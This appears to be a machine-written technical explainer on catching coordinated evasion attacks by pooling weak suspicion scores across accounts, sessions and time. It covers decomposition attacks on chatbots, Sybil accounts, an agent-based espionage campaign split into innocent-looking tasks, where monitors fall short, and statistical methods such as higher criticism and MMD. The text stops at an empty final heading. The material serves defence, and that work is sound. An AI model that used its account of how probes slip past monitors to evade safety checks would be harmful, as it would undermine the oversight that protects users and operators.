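# Detecting coordinated evasion attacks by pooling weak signals across accounts, devices and time

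## Why detectors that judge one event at a time miss coordinated attacks

An evasion attack is an attempt to make a deployed machine-learning model or filter misjudge an input, without tampering with its training. Examples include misspelling a word to get spam past a mail filter, changing a few pixels so that an image classifier labels a dog as a truck, and rewording a forbidden request until a chatbot's safety filter allows it. Because these systems usually judge each input separately, an attacker can spread many attempts over accounts, devices or weeks so that none looks alarming on its own. Defenders can counter this by pooling, which combines the traces of many events into one verdict.

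Evasion rarely succeeds on the first try, so an attack usually leaves several events to pool. Each input that an attacker sends is a probe, whether or not it succeeds, and all the probes that serve one attacker's goal make up a campaign. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends a model many slightly changed inputs and uses the answers to find one that the model misclassifies. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran a standard query-based attack against an image classifier 100 times. The attack needed about 63 queries on average before the classifier made a mistake, or about 72 when the classifier had been trained to resist. An attacker who could read the model's internals needed only about 7 and 21 queries, respectively. Every attempt eventually succeeded, so the classifier alone did not stop the attacks, but anyone watching the traffic would usually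 have had several chances to notice them, and often dozens.

### Scores, thresholds and mild probes

A single-event detector examines each input or conversation by itself and keeps no record of earlier ones. It typically gives the event a suspicion score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. For example, in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) had language models score transcripts of AI agents from 1 to 10. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent events that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

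Every false alarm blocks an innocent request or takes up a reviewer's time, so a service can tolerate false alarms on only a small share of its innocent traffic. Pramod and colleagues therefore cap the false-positive rate at 10 per cent of innocent transcripts, then measure how much each monitor catches. Even a 10 per cent rate is far too high for a large service, because it would produce 100,000 false alarms a day on a million innocent requests.

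Suppose a service sets its threshold at a suspicion score that only one innocent request in a thousand reaches. A probe that scores higher than 95 per cent of innocent requests still falls well below the threshold and gets through. Forty such probes would all get through, even though only about two in forty innocent requests should score that high. Anyone who saw the forty together would be suspicious, but a single-event detector judges each one separately.

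In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that these pieces carry a signal, but a weak one. They ran the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 on pieces of biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse, and on pieces of similar questions that the models answer. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random innocent one; random guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored only 0.60 on the pieces, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get the model to answer a forbidden question outright. After training on examples of these same attacks, it scored 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

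Single-event detectors can do very well when a whole attack takes place in one conversation. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard monitor caught essentially all such attacks at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent of sessions. The researchers then built an attack in which a coordinating model gave narrow, ordinary-sounding jobs to agents in separate accounts. At modest false-positive rates, the same monitor caught this attack about a fifth of the time, because the evidence was no longer in any one transcript.

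### From judging inputs to watching the attack

Researchers who worked on images had met a related difficulty years earlier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gets it wrong. Since nobody had managed to make classifiers label these inputs correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten such detectors from seven papers and defeated all of them. (One of the ten tested whole batches of images, and it fared no better.)

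Some of the ten detectors failed against an attacker who was not trying to evade them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, two detectors had to flag 40 per cent of innocent images to catch 70 per cent of adversarial ones, though their designers had never claimed that they worked on that set. Another had caught 99 per cent of older, simpler attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81 per cent and flagged 28 per cent of innocent images. One promising signature of an attack existed only because of the test data. In the handwritten digits that researchers often use for testing, the border pixels are nearly always blank, and the attack left faint marks there. The best of the ten detectors forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, but the changes were still invisible to the eye.

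Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. They studied only image detectors, some of which failed only against an attacker who knew exactly how they worked, so the finding does not prove that every possible detector would fail, but it gave researchers a good reason to look elsewhere. Two years later, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tested whether a sequence of queries looked like somebody making an adversarial image, rather than whether a given image was adversarial. Their defence is a stateful detector, meaning that how it classifies an input also depends on earlier inputs, and they set its threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images.

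Other parts of security have long used this idea. As Eykholt and colleagues point out, a login page can lock an account after too many wrong passwords without knowing which guess would have worked. Similarly, a stateful detector can catch someone searching for an input that fools the model without being able to recognise that input.

### Four ways to spread the probes

The easiest case for the defender is one account trying repeatedly. For example, a customer of an image-recognition service uploads a picture, then keeps altering it slightly and uploading it again until the label changes. All the probes are in that account's history. Chen and colleagues designed their detector for this setting.

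An actor is harder to detect when it uses many Sybil accounts, which look independent but have a single owner. If a service keeps a separate history for each account, each history may contain only one probe, so the defender needs linkage, meaning evidence that different accounts, devices or requests belong to the same actor. Splitting work across sessions creates much the same problem. Brown and colleagues recount an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used the coding agent Claude Code against thirty targets and outside software split the operation into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

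Attackers who have never met can use the same technique. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a working phishing-page detector in which the evasive pages used none of the attacks from the academic literature, only simple tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. If two phishers blur the same logo, a defender can pool the related traces they leave to recognise the trick, but can't conclude from those traces that the two are one person.

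An attacker may also rehearse on one device and then use what works on many others. In a 2018 tax fraud in China, another case from Eykholt and colleagues' collection, two fraudsters fed synthetic faces to a face-recognition app through a modified phone that bypassed the camera. The model was in the app, apparently with no limit on tries. If every phone has the same model, an input that works on one will probably work on many of the rest. A central defender sees none of the rehearsal unless the devices report it. Chen and colleagues likewise accept that their detector cannot catch attacks prepared entirely offline.

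### The five steps of a pooling detector

A pooling detector scores each event, sorts the events into groups, accumulates the scores or traces in each group, decides whether the result is too high to be innocent, and responds. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor follows these steps closely. A standard monitor scores each request from 0 to 1. The system then places the request in a cluster with earlier requests of similar meaning from all users, and keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster. When the sum of a cluster's highest scores exceeds a set threshold, a language model reads those entries together and decides whether the system should allow or refuse the current request.

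Pooling scores from many events mostly adds up noise if the individual scores carry almost no signal. This can happen with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. Pramod and colleagues found that monitors that judged the content of the conversation, rather than the agent's actions, detected it with an AUC of only 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

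Events can be grouped too narrowly or too broadly. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that an attack split across several histories may pass, while merging unrelated innocent requests can make them look harmful together and cause false blocks. A group that is too broad also suffers from dilution, the loss of signal when a campaign's probes are mixed with many innocent events. During two months of trial attacks on their monitor, Brown and colleagues saw campaigns scatter over neighbouring clusters merely because the wording differed, so they changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters.

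Which prompts a detector keeps also matters. Brown and colleagues found in 2025 that keeping a user's most recent prompts works when about every second prompt is harmful but fails when innocent prompts crowd out the harmful ones. Keeping up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts worked better. It raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the larger of two models processed the collection, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one. Large amounts of innocent filler still increased false alarms. A long memory can also cause repeated false alarms, as it did at first in the 2026 monitor, where ambiguous entries stayed in the clusters.

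Deciding whether a group of events is an attack still requires a threshold. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed detectors that look for queries too similar to earlier ones, and derived upper bounds on how much these can detect. For these detectors too, catching more attacks means more false positives. A detector's usefulness also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all events or groups that belong to a campaign. With 100 innocent conversations for every attack conversation, the 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues caught 65.8 per cent of campaigns while refusing a request in 1.47 per cent of innocent conversations. The best single-conversation monitor caught 55 per cent at the same refusal rate. The improvement is real but doesn't solve the problem, because a 1.47 per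 cent rate still means refusing a request in about 400 of 27,200 innocent conversations.

Finally, the response may come too late. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses attackers who train a rival model on another model's answers, and concludes from public reports that defences which examine sets of related queries probably work only after the fact so far. An immediate ban also has a drawback, because it tells the attacker which query triggered it. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest banning the account after a random number of further queries, although each of those queries gives the attack another chance to succeed. Because a banned attacker can open a new account, these researchers count how many accounts a successful attack uses up. Needing more accounts does not deter attackers if accounts are nearly free.

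### Resemblance and excess

Defenders pool two kinds of traces. The first is resemblance between inputs. Successive probes in a query-based attack are close variants of each other, and a detector can pick this up without having to judge whether a particular input is harmful. Innocent inputs can also resemble each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of stills from a CCTV camera, which a similarity detector may flag as an attack.

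The other is an excess of mildly suspicious events, even if the probes look nothing like one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* describes a defence that counts how many of an account's inputs lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, where adversarial examples tend to lie. A large number of such inputs is unusual, even though a single one means little. However, an attacker with several accounts can keep the count for each one low.

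A total can also show an excess when no individual event looks suspicious. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, study this in review fraud, a related problem in which plausible-looking accounts jointly shift a product's ratings. For each product and period, they measure how far the spread of ratings is from the usual one and subtract the distance that chance alone would produce with that many ratings. A positive result means that the ratings are abnormal, but it does not show who is responsible, or even that anyone coordinated.

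Guo and colleagues score each account by adding up the rating results from the periods in which it posted. They tested this by planting simulated fraudsters in historical Amazon reviews, keeping the fake ratings the same while reusing the accounts more and more. At the lowest level of reuse, the scores separated fraudsters from real reviewers no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.500, and at the highest the AUC was 0.797. The method does not cover throwaway accounts, even when they clearly distort the ratings. In a further test with a mixture of fraud types, using either rating distortion or accounts repeatedly acting together alone gave an AUC of at most 0.750, while a simple combination of the two gave 0.874.

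## How weak signals add up

A pooling detector combines many suspicion scores into one number, and the best way to combine them depends mainly on what share of the pooled events are probes. Statisticians worked out most of this for other purposes, such as combining the results of separate experiments.

### The square-root law

The simplest case is a group of events that are either all innocent or all probes. For any score, the defender can compute a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a probe gets that score divided by the probability that an innocent event does. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that no test with the same false-positive rate catches more probes than one based on this ratio. (Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma* gives a short modern statement.) If the events are independent,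 so that one innocent score carries no information about the next, their ratios multiply, and the best way to pool them is to sum their log-likelihood ratios.

Suppose innocent scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0,1), and probe scores follow N(m,1), the same bell curve moved up by m. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is then mx − m²/2. Since m is the same for every event, summing these ratios is equivalent to summing the scores. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) likewise shows that the plain sum is the most powerful statistic for detecting a shifted normal mean.

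The sum of n innocent scores has mean 0 and standard deviation √n. The sum of n probe scores has mean nm and the same standard deviation, so the signal grows in proportion to n while the noise grows only in proportion to √n. Dividing by √n gives the standardised sum:

Z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / √n

Z follows N(0, 1) for an innocent group and N(m√n, 1) for a group of n probes, so pooling n probes multiplies the shift by √n.

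Suppose m is 0.3 and the defender accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of innocent groups, which sets the threshold for Z at 2.33. A single probe then exceeds the threshold 2 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for an innocent event. With 100 probes the shift is 3, and the detector catches the campaign 75 per cent of the time. With 200 probes it catches 97 per cent. The forty probes in the earlier example each score higher than 95 per cent of innocent requests, which means at least 1.64 on this scale. Their standardised sum would be at least 10.4, which innocent traffic would practically never reach.

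The same arithmetic shows how many probes the weak detectors described earlier would need under ideal conditions. If scores are normally distributed, each AUC corresponds to a value of m (an m of 0.3 gives an AUC of 0.58), and catching 90 per cent of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent of groups takes about 13/m² probes. Llama Guard 3, with its AUC of 0.60 on the pieces of decomposition attacks, would need about 100 pieces. After training raised its AUC to 0.76, it would need 13. The monitors that detected prompt injection with an AUC of 0.52 would need about 2,600 probes. These figures are optimistic because they assume independent scores and a group that contains the whole campaign and nothing else. Doubling m cuts the number of probes needed to a quarter, so a pooling system benefits greatly from a better single-event detector.

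Some events may carry more information than others. If the expected shift of event i is mᵢ, the best sum multiplies each score by its own mᵢ, and the standardised shift becomes the square root of the sum of the mᵢ². An event with no expected shift gets a weight of zero. The defender can rarely weight events this well, because it requires knowing in advance which events are likely to be probes.

### Dilution

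If only k of the group's N events are probes, the innocent events add noise but no signal, so the standardised shift falls to km/√N. In the table, the group grows while the number of probes stays at 100, m at 0.3 and the false-positive rate at 1 per cent of groups.

| Events in the group | Standardised shift | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 8% |
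| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2% |

In a group of 10,000 events, 100 probes are no easier to detect than one probe on its own. The defender's chances would return to 75 per cent only if the attacker sent 1,000 probes into that group.

Groups that are too narrow also lose signal. If the defender splits the 100 probes evenly over ten clean groups and keeps the chance of any false alarm among the ten at 1 per cent, the chance that at least one group raises an alarm is only about 15 per cent.

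If q is the share of the group's events that are probes, the shift is m√(kq). Collecting only half the probes, with no innocent events, therefore has the same effect as collecting all of them along with an equal number of innocent events. Either mistake reduces detection from 75 to 42 per cent. A defender can tolerate errors of that size, but not a group in which only one event in a hundred is a probe. The scores were the same in every row of the table, so grouping alone determined whether the detector was useful.

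### Pooling when probes are rare

Sometimes the defender has no basis for grouping events and must search the whole stream. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 events are probes, which score on average μ standard deviations above innocent events. The standardised sum of all the scores then rises by only μ/10. Even if μ were 4.3, a test on the sum that raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of innocent streams would catch the campaign only about 3 per cent of the time. The ordinary fluctuation of the total hides the probes once they number far fewer than the square root of the number of events, which here is 1,000.

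Other ways of pooling give more weight to the highest scores. Most start by converting each score to a p-value, the chance that an innocent event would score at least as high. For innocent events, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Stouffer's method converts the p-values to normal scores and adds them, so if the original scores are already normal, this is the same as the plain sum. *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007) traces this method to a footnote. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, which gives very small p-values more weight, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value, which belongs to the highest score.

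Two groups of ten events show the difference. In the first, all ten p-values are 0.2, while the second has one p-value of 0.0001 and nine of 0.5. The last two columns give, for each method, the probability that an innocent group would look at least as suspicious.

| Method | Formula | Ten at 0.2 | One at 0.0001, nine at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer (plain sum) | Σ Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) | 0.004 | 0.12 |
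| Fisher | −2 Σ log pᵢ | 0.041 | 0.057 |
| Tippett (maximum score) | min pᵢ | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the normal curve. The sum easily detects ten mildly suspicious events, which the maximum misses entirely, while the reverse is true for one glaring event. Fisher's method falls between the two. No method is best for every kind of signal. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy cite a 1954 proof by Birnbaum that any way of combining p-values that consistently treats smaller ones as stronger evidence is the best for some kind of signal. Fisher's method does not help with rare probes in a large stream. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, proved that it fails there because, like the plain sum, it adds up contributions from all the innocent events.

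A top-k sum, which the 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues applies to its clusters, is a compromise between the sum and the maximum. It sorts the scores from highest to lowest and adds the first k:

Tₖ = x₍₁₎ + x₍₂₎ + … + x₍ₖ₎

*On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) gives the equivalent statistic for Fisher's method, which is −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the m smallest p-values, with m chosen from the data. The threshold for a top-k sum must account for the selection of the highest scores, because these are high even in a large group of innocent events. In a million innocent events, the top 100 scores average about 4.0. If k is much too large, the sum includes mostly innocent events, and if k is too small, it leaves out most of the campaign.

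### Higher criticism and the detection boundary

Higher criticism avoids the need to choose k. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, whose 1976 class notes describe a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is delighted to find 11 significant at the 5 per cent level, although 12.5 would be expected by chance alone. Tukey proposed a test of how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance.

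Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5 per cent level to every level up to a limit, usually one half, and took the largest excess. The detector sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest, so that p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, and computes:

HC = max over i of √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

The first term in the bracket is the share of events with p-values of at most p₍ᵢ₎, and the second is the share expected by chance. For example, if 140 of 10,000 events have p-values of at most 0.01, that is 40 more than the expected 100. The standard deviation of that count is about 10, so the score at this level is 4. The detector repeats the calculation at each level and keeps the highest result.

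Taking a maximum over so many levels means that one extreme score that arose by chance can set off the alarm. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, measured this risk by simulating pure noise with between 1,000 and 125,000 scores. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent of innocent sets, they needed a threshold of about 10. When they ignored p-values below 1/n, where n is the number of scores, a threshold of about 4 was enough for sets of any size they simulated. To keep false alarms to 0.1 per cent, they needed a threshold of about 30 with all p-values included and about 5 without the smallest ones. They therefore often recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n.

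An excess is easiest to detect well above the probes' own average score. Suppose a million events include 1,000 probes whose scores are shifted up by 2. About half the probes score above 2, but so do about 22,700 innocent events, and the excess is 3.2 standard deviations. Only about 23 probes score above 4, but only 32 innocent events do, so the excess rises to 4.0 standard deviations. Higher criticism automatically searches for the threshold where the excess is most significant. If tests are set to falsely flag 1 per cent of innocent streams, the plain sum would detect this campaign 37 per cent of the time and the maximum about 15 per cent. When Donoho and Jin simulated these conditions 100 times, the higher-criticism scores with and without the signals were well separated.

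If the defender knew both the share ε of probes and their shift μ, the likelihood ratio would again be the best test. An event with score x would add log(1 − ε + ε·exp(μx − μ²/2)) to the sum. With one probe in 10,000 events and a shift of 3, this contribution is close to zero for ordinary scores and substantial only for scores above about 4.6. In practice, the defender does not know ε or μ, and a likelihood-ratio test built on wrong values may fail, whereas higher criticism does not require either value.

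It also comes close to the limit of what any method can do. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) credits the discovery of that limit, the detection boundary, to Ingster in 1999. Donoho and Jin write the number of probes as n^(1−β), so that a larger β means rarer probes, and their shift as μ = √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm and r measures strength. The boundary is then:

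- r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

As the stream grows, both of higher criticism's error rates tend to zero above this line, while every test becomes no better than guessing below it. For 100 probes among 1,000,000 events, β is 2/3, which puts the line at r = 1/6. The campaign's presence therefore becomes detectable near a shift of 2.1.

The figure of 2.1 applies in the limit of ever larger streams, though, and Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require an enormous number of events. A million is not enough, because with 100 probes among them and a shift of 2.1, the expected excess is at most about 0.6 of a standard deviation at any level, far below a threshold of 4. With a million events, the campaign would start to show at a shift of around 3 and would be obvious at 3.5.

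The maximum performs nearly as well as higher criticism with 100 probes in a million, since its own boundary is at a shift of 2.2. Its disadvantage grows as probes become more common. With 1,000 probes, its boundary is still 1.5, while the theoretical limit falls to zero on this scale. With fewer than about 32 probes, the two boundaries coincide. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same three ranges when testing whether any of many variables influences an outcome. Pooling all the variables was essentially optimal when many of them mattered, and looking for individual standouts was optimal when very few did. In between, both methods could be powerless, and only higher criticism worked well.

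Real suspicion scores seldom follow a normal curve. Higher criticism can still use them because it needs only p-values, but probes must be stronger to be detectable if high innocent scores are more common than the normal curve predicts. For double-exponential scores, which have many more extremes, Donoho and Jin's 2004 formulas imply that 100 probes in a million become detectable when they raise scores by 3.3 standard deviations. A test based on the highest score alone would need a rise of 6.5. A defender whose innocent traffic contains many odd but harmless events should therefore expect to detect only stronger probes, and should not rely on the highest score alone.

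The p-values also have to be accurate. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene measurements from leukaemia patients and obtained a score of 6.1. Based on simulations with normal noise, chance would produce such a score about 5 times in 100,000. Shuffling the actual measurements to remove any real difference between the patients gave a probability of about 1 in 100. Either result suggests a real signal, but a monitoring system that relied on the first calculation could raise 200 times as many false alarms as its operators expected.

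### Knowing that a campaign exists and finding its probes

An alarm from higher criticism shows that a stream contains more high scores than chance explains, but not which events are responsible. Suppose the 100 probes in a million events have a shift of 3.5. About 3 innocent events should score above 4.5, and the probes add about 16. Nineteen high scores where about 3 are expected leave little doubt that something is wrong. But the other 84 probes score lower, and nothing distinguishes the 3 innocent events among the 19. Lowering the cut-off to 3.5 would catch about 50 probes but also about 233 innocent events, so about four out of five suspects would be innocent.

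Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, set out how much stronger the signal must be to identify its members. They count every missed probe and every wrongly flagged innocent event as an error. When r is below β, even the best possible list of suspects contains about as many errors as there are probes, which is no improvement on flagging nobody. Above that line it becomes possible to find most of the probes, though some mistakes remain. To find them all without a mistake, r must exceed (1 + √(1 − β))². For 100 probes among a million events, the three requirements are:

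| Goal | Shift needed in theory |
|---|---|
| Detect that probes are present | 2.1 |
| Begin to pick them out | 4.3 |
| Find all of them without error | 8.3 |

The middle figure is again a limit for large streams. At exactly 4.3, a cut-off of 4.3 would find 50 of the 100 probes and flag about 9 innocent events.

A defender who knows that a campaign is under way, but not which accounts are part of it, can start an investigation, collect more evidence or temporarily apply stricter rules to everyone. That knowledge does not justify banning any particular account, since most high-scoring accounts may be innocent.

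Structure in the data can close much of this gap. *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model* (2022) considers how to find populations on which a model's performance has changed, and concludes that identifying them may not be much harder than detecting that some exist. The same applies to probes that arrive in recognisable groups. Divide the million events into 10,000 groups of 100, and let one group contain all the probes. Even with a threshold so strict that the 10,000 groups together produce a false alarm only 1 per cent of the time, a shift of 0.6 per probe is enough to catch that group 89 per cent of the time. Without groups, the defender would have needed a shift of more than 4 to begin picking out the probes. With them, the alarm itself points to the right hundred events. (How to set thresholds for many groups belongs with the cost of false alarms, discussed later.)

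### When innocent scores rise together

All these calculations treat scores from innocent activity as independent, but those scores often rise for a shared reason. A news story about a poisoning may prompt thousands of people to ask a chatbot similar, alarming questions. An app update may slightly change every photograph its users upload. In both cases, many innocent scores rise at once, much as scores would during an attack.

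If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is no longer n but

n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Walsh (1947), in *Concerning the Effect of Intraclass Correlation on Certain Significance Tests*, studied how this kind of correlation distorts standard tests. The second term grows with n, so it is easy to underestimate. For 100 probes with m = 0.3, a correlation of only 0.01 nearly doubles the variance and cuts the detection rate from 75 to 42 per cent, even after the defender has corrected the threshold. At a correlation of 0.05, the rate is 14 per cent. Comparing the scores two at a time would not reveal such a weak correlation.

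Correlation also limits what more probes can add. As n grows, the standardised shift approaches m/√ρ. However many probes there are, they provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones if the correlation is 0.01, or ten if it is 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, the detector never catches more than about 8 per cent of campaigns.

A defender who overlooks the correlation also gets more false alarms, especially in large groups. At a correlation of 0.01, a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of innocent groups would flag 5 per cent of innocent groups of 100 and 41 per cent of innocent groups of 10,000.

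Sometimes the defender can remove noise that all events share. Kotekal and Gao (2021), in *Minimax rates for sparse signal detection under correlation*, model each score as a possible shift plus shared noise and event-specific noise. In the extreme case where all the noise is shared, subtracting the average score from every event's score removes it, and any remaining difference reveals a signal. This works as long as at least one event is innocent. If every event is a probe with the same shift, subtracting the average removes the signal too.

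For intermediate cases, Kotekal and Gao found that weak correlation makes no real difference to the best achievable test, moderate correlation can make detection harder, and strong correlation can make it easier. Moderate correlation makes detection harder when nearly all the events carry a signal, because few clean events remain for estimating the common component. Their results ignore constant factors and cover shifts in unknown directions, so a defender who simply adds up scores may still need to account for a correlation of 0.01.

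A defender can correct for a shared disturbance by comparing the suspicious group with innocent events from the same period. If 10,000 such events share the disturbance, subtracting their average from the average of the 100 probes restores the detection rate to 75 per cent at a correlation of 0.01. Adding those events to the group instead would hide the campaign. The comparison fails if the disturbance affects only the suspicious group. For example, if the group consists of questions about one poison and a news story makes people ask about it, ordinary traffic from the same hour cannot correct for the story's effect.

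Higher criticism also needs a correction for correlated noise. According to *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009), the standard version performs poorly in such noise because it makes little use of how the scores are related. The modified version uses these correlations to improve detection, but the defender must first learn them from innocent traffic.

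## Testing a batch of inputs instead of a single input

The methods described so far need a suspicion score for every event. A defender can also pool the inputs themselves, using a two-sample test to check whether a batch of recent inputs and a trusted sample of ordinary ones could have come from the same distribution. The basic form of the test needs the trusted sample but no examples of attacks.

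### How the test works

The defender first needs a measure of how far apart two sets of inputs are. Most researchers in this field use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that gives the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel, for example, equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. A number called the bandwidth controls how quickly it falls. Let x and x′ be random inputs from the trusted source, and y and y′ random inputs from the source of the batch. Then

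MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average over many pairs. The first two terms measure how similar the inputs within each set are to each other, and the last measures how similar the two sets are. If the average similarity is 0.50 within the trusted sample, 0.54 within the batch and 0.49 between them, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.54 − 0.98 = 0.06. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. With a suitable kernel the reverse also holds, so MMD can in principle reveal any difference at all.

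MMD also has an equivalent definition that resembles pooling suspicion scores. A defender who pools scores checks whether the average of one function of the input is higher than usual across the batch. MMD is the largest gap between the batch average and the usual average that any function in a large family can produce, so the defender doesn't have to pick the right function in advance.

Two samples from the same source still differ a little by chance. The permutation test finds out how much:

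1. Compute the MMD between the trusted sample and the batch.
2. Mix the two sets together, shuffle them, deal them out into two new sets of the original sizes, and compute the MMD between those.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
4. Flag the batch if its original MMD is higher than 95 per cent of the shuffled values.

If the batch is innocent, the original division into two sets is as arbitrary as any shuffled one, so its MMD lands in the top 5 per cent only 5 per cent of the time, whatever the inputs look like. That false-positive rate is too high for a busy service. A million innocent requests a day, in batches of 100, would produce 500 false alarms. A real system would need a stricter threshold, especially since it repeats the test all day, a problem the next section deals with.

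### The dispute over adversarial images

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argued that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) later made a similar argument precise by proving that, in a simple two-class problem, a classifier's error rate on adversarial inputs is at most its error rate on ordinary inputs plus the distance between the two distributions. If a classifier gets 5 per cent of ordinary inputs wrong and 95 per cent of adversarial ones, that distance must be at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2. A successful attack therefore leaves a difference between the distributions, but a particular test on a batch of realistic size may not detect it.

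Grosse and colleagues tested MMD with a Gaussian kernel on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data. They counted an attack as detected at a given batch size only if all 200 repetitions of the test flagged it. For most combinations of attack and data, 50 adversarial examples were enough. The test needed a batch of 50 on all three datasets to detect the gradient attack, which slightly changes every input value. On the digits, it needed 100 to detect the saliency attack, which changes only the values that matter most, about 20 pixels per digit. An attack on decision trees changed about one pixel per digit, and the test failed to detect it even with 500 examples.

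The measured distances explain this pattern. The MMD between ordinary test digits and the training digits was 0.105. A strong gradient attack raised it to 0.603 and the saliency attack to 0.14, while the decision-tree attack left it at 0.1. The test depends on how much an attack alters the inputs, and a successful attack may alter them very little.

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The test correctly passed ordinary images, but it also passed a set of 100 adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 it missed the attack even with all 10,000 images in the test set, although the attack wasn't designed to evade the test. They concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged the weakness in a footnote to their paper,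 adding that such attacks take more computation.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 but attributed it to how earlier researchers had used the test. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels poorly captures what an image shows, and the earlier researchers had not tuned its bandwidth. Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are independent, but an attacker may make several adversarial images from one photograph.

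Their version, semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), also compares images by their features in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which represent the content of the image. An altered picture of a dog has features quite unlike those of natural images, even though it still looks like a dog to a person. SAMMD tunes the kernel on one part of the data to make the difference stand out as clearly as possible from the noise, then runs the test on the rest, because a kernel tuned and tested on the same images could find a difference in pure noise. It also replaces shuffling with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the MMD by random weights. The weights of neighbouring inputs can be correlated to imitate dependence between the inputs. But at the setting Gao and colleagues chose, that correlation is less than 1 per cent, so the bootstrap can imitate very little dependence.

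With batches of 500 images, SAMMD had the highest detection rate of the valid tests in the comparison for all six attacks. It wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of innocent batches on photographs of house numbers and 4.9 per cent on a larger image collection, close to the intended 5 per cent. Two other versions used features from detectors that judge single images, and they flagged far too many innocent batches because those features reacted to any small disturbance.

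Gao and colleagues showed that the earlier test had missed a real difference. They don't fully answer Carlini and Wagner, though, because the attacks they tested could change each pixel by up to a fixed limit, set between 6 and 20 brightness levels out of 255, and did not search for the smallest change that worked. They also tuned the kernel on 500 adversarial images from the same attack, which a defender may not have when a campaign begins. They did test attackers who tried to lower the MMD while fooling the classifier. The resulting images fooled it only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for ordinary adversarial images, and SAMMD still detected them.

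### Small batches and mixed batches

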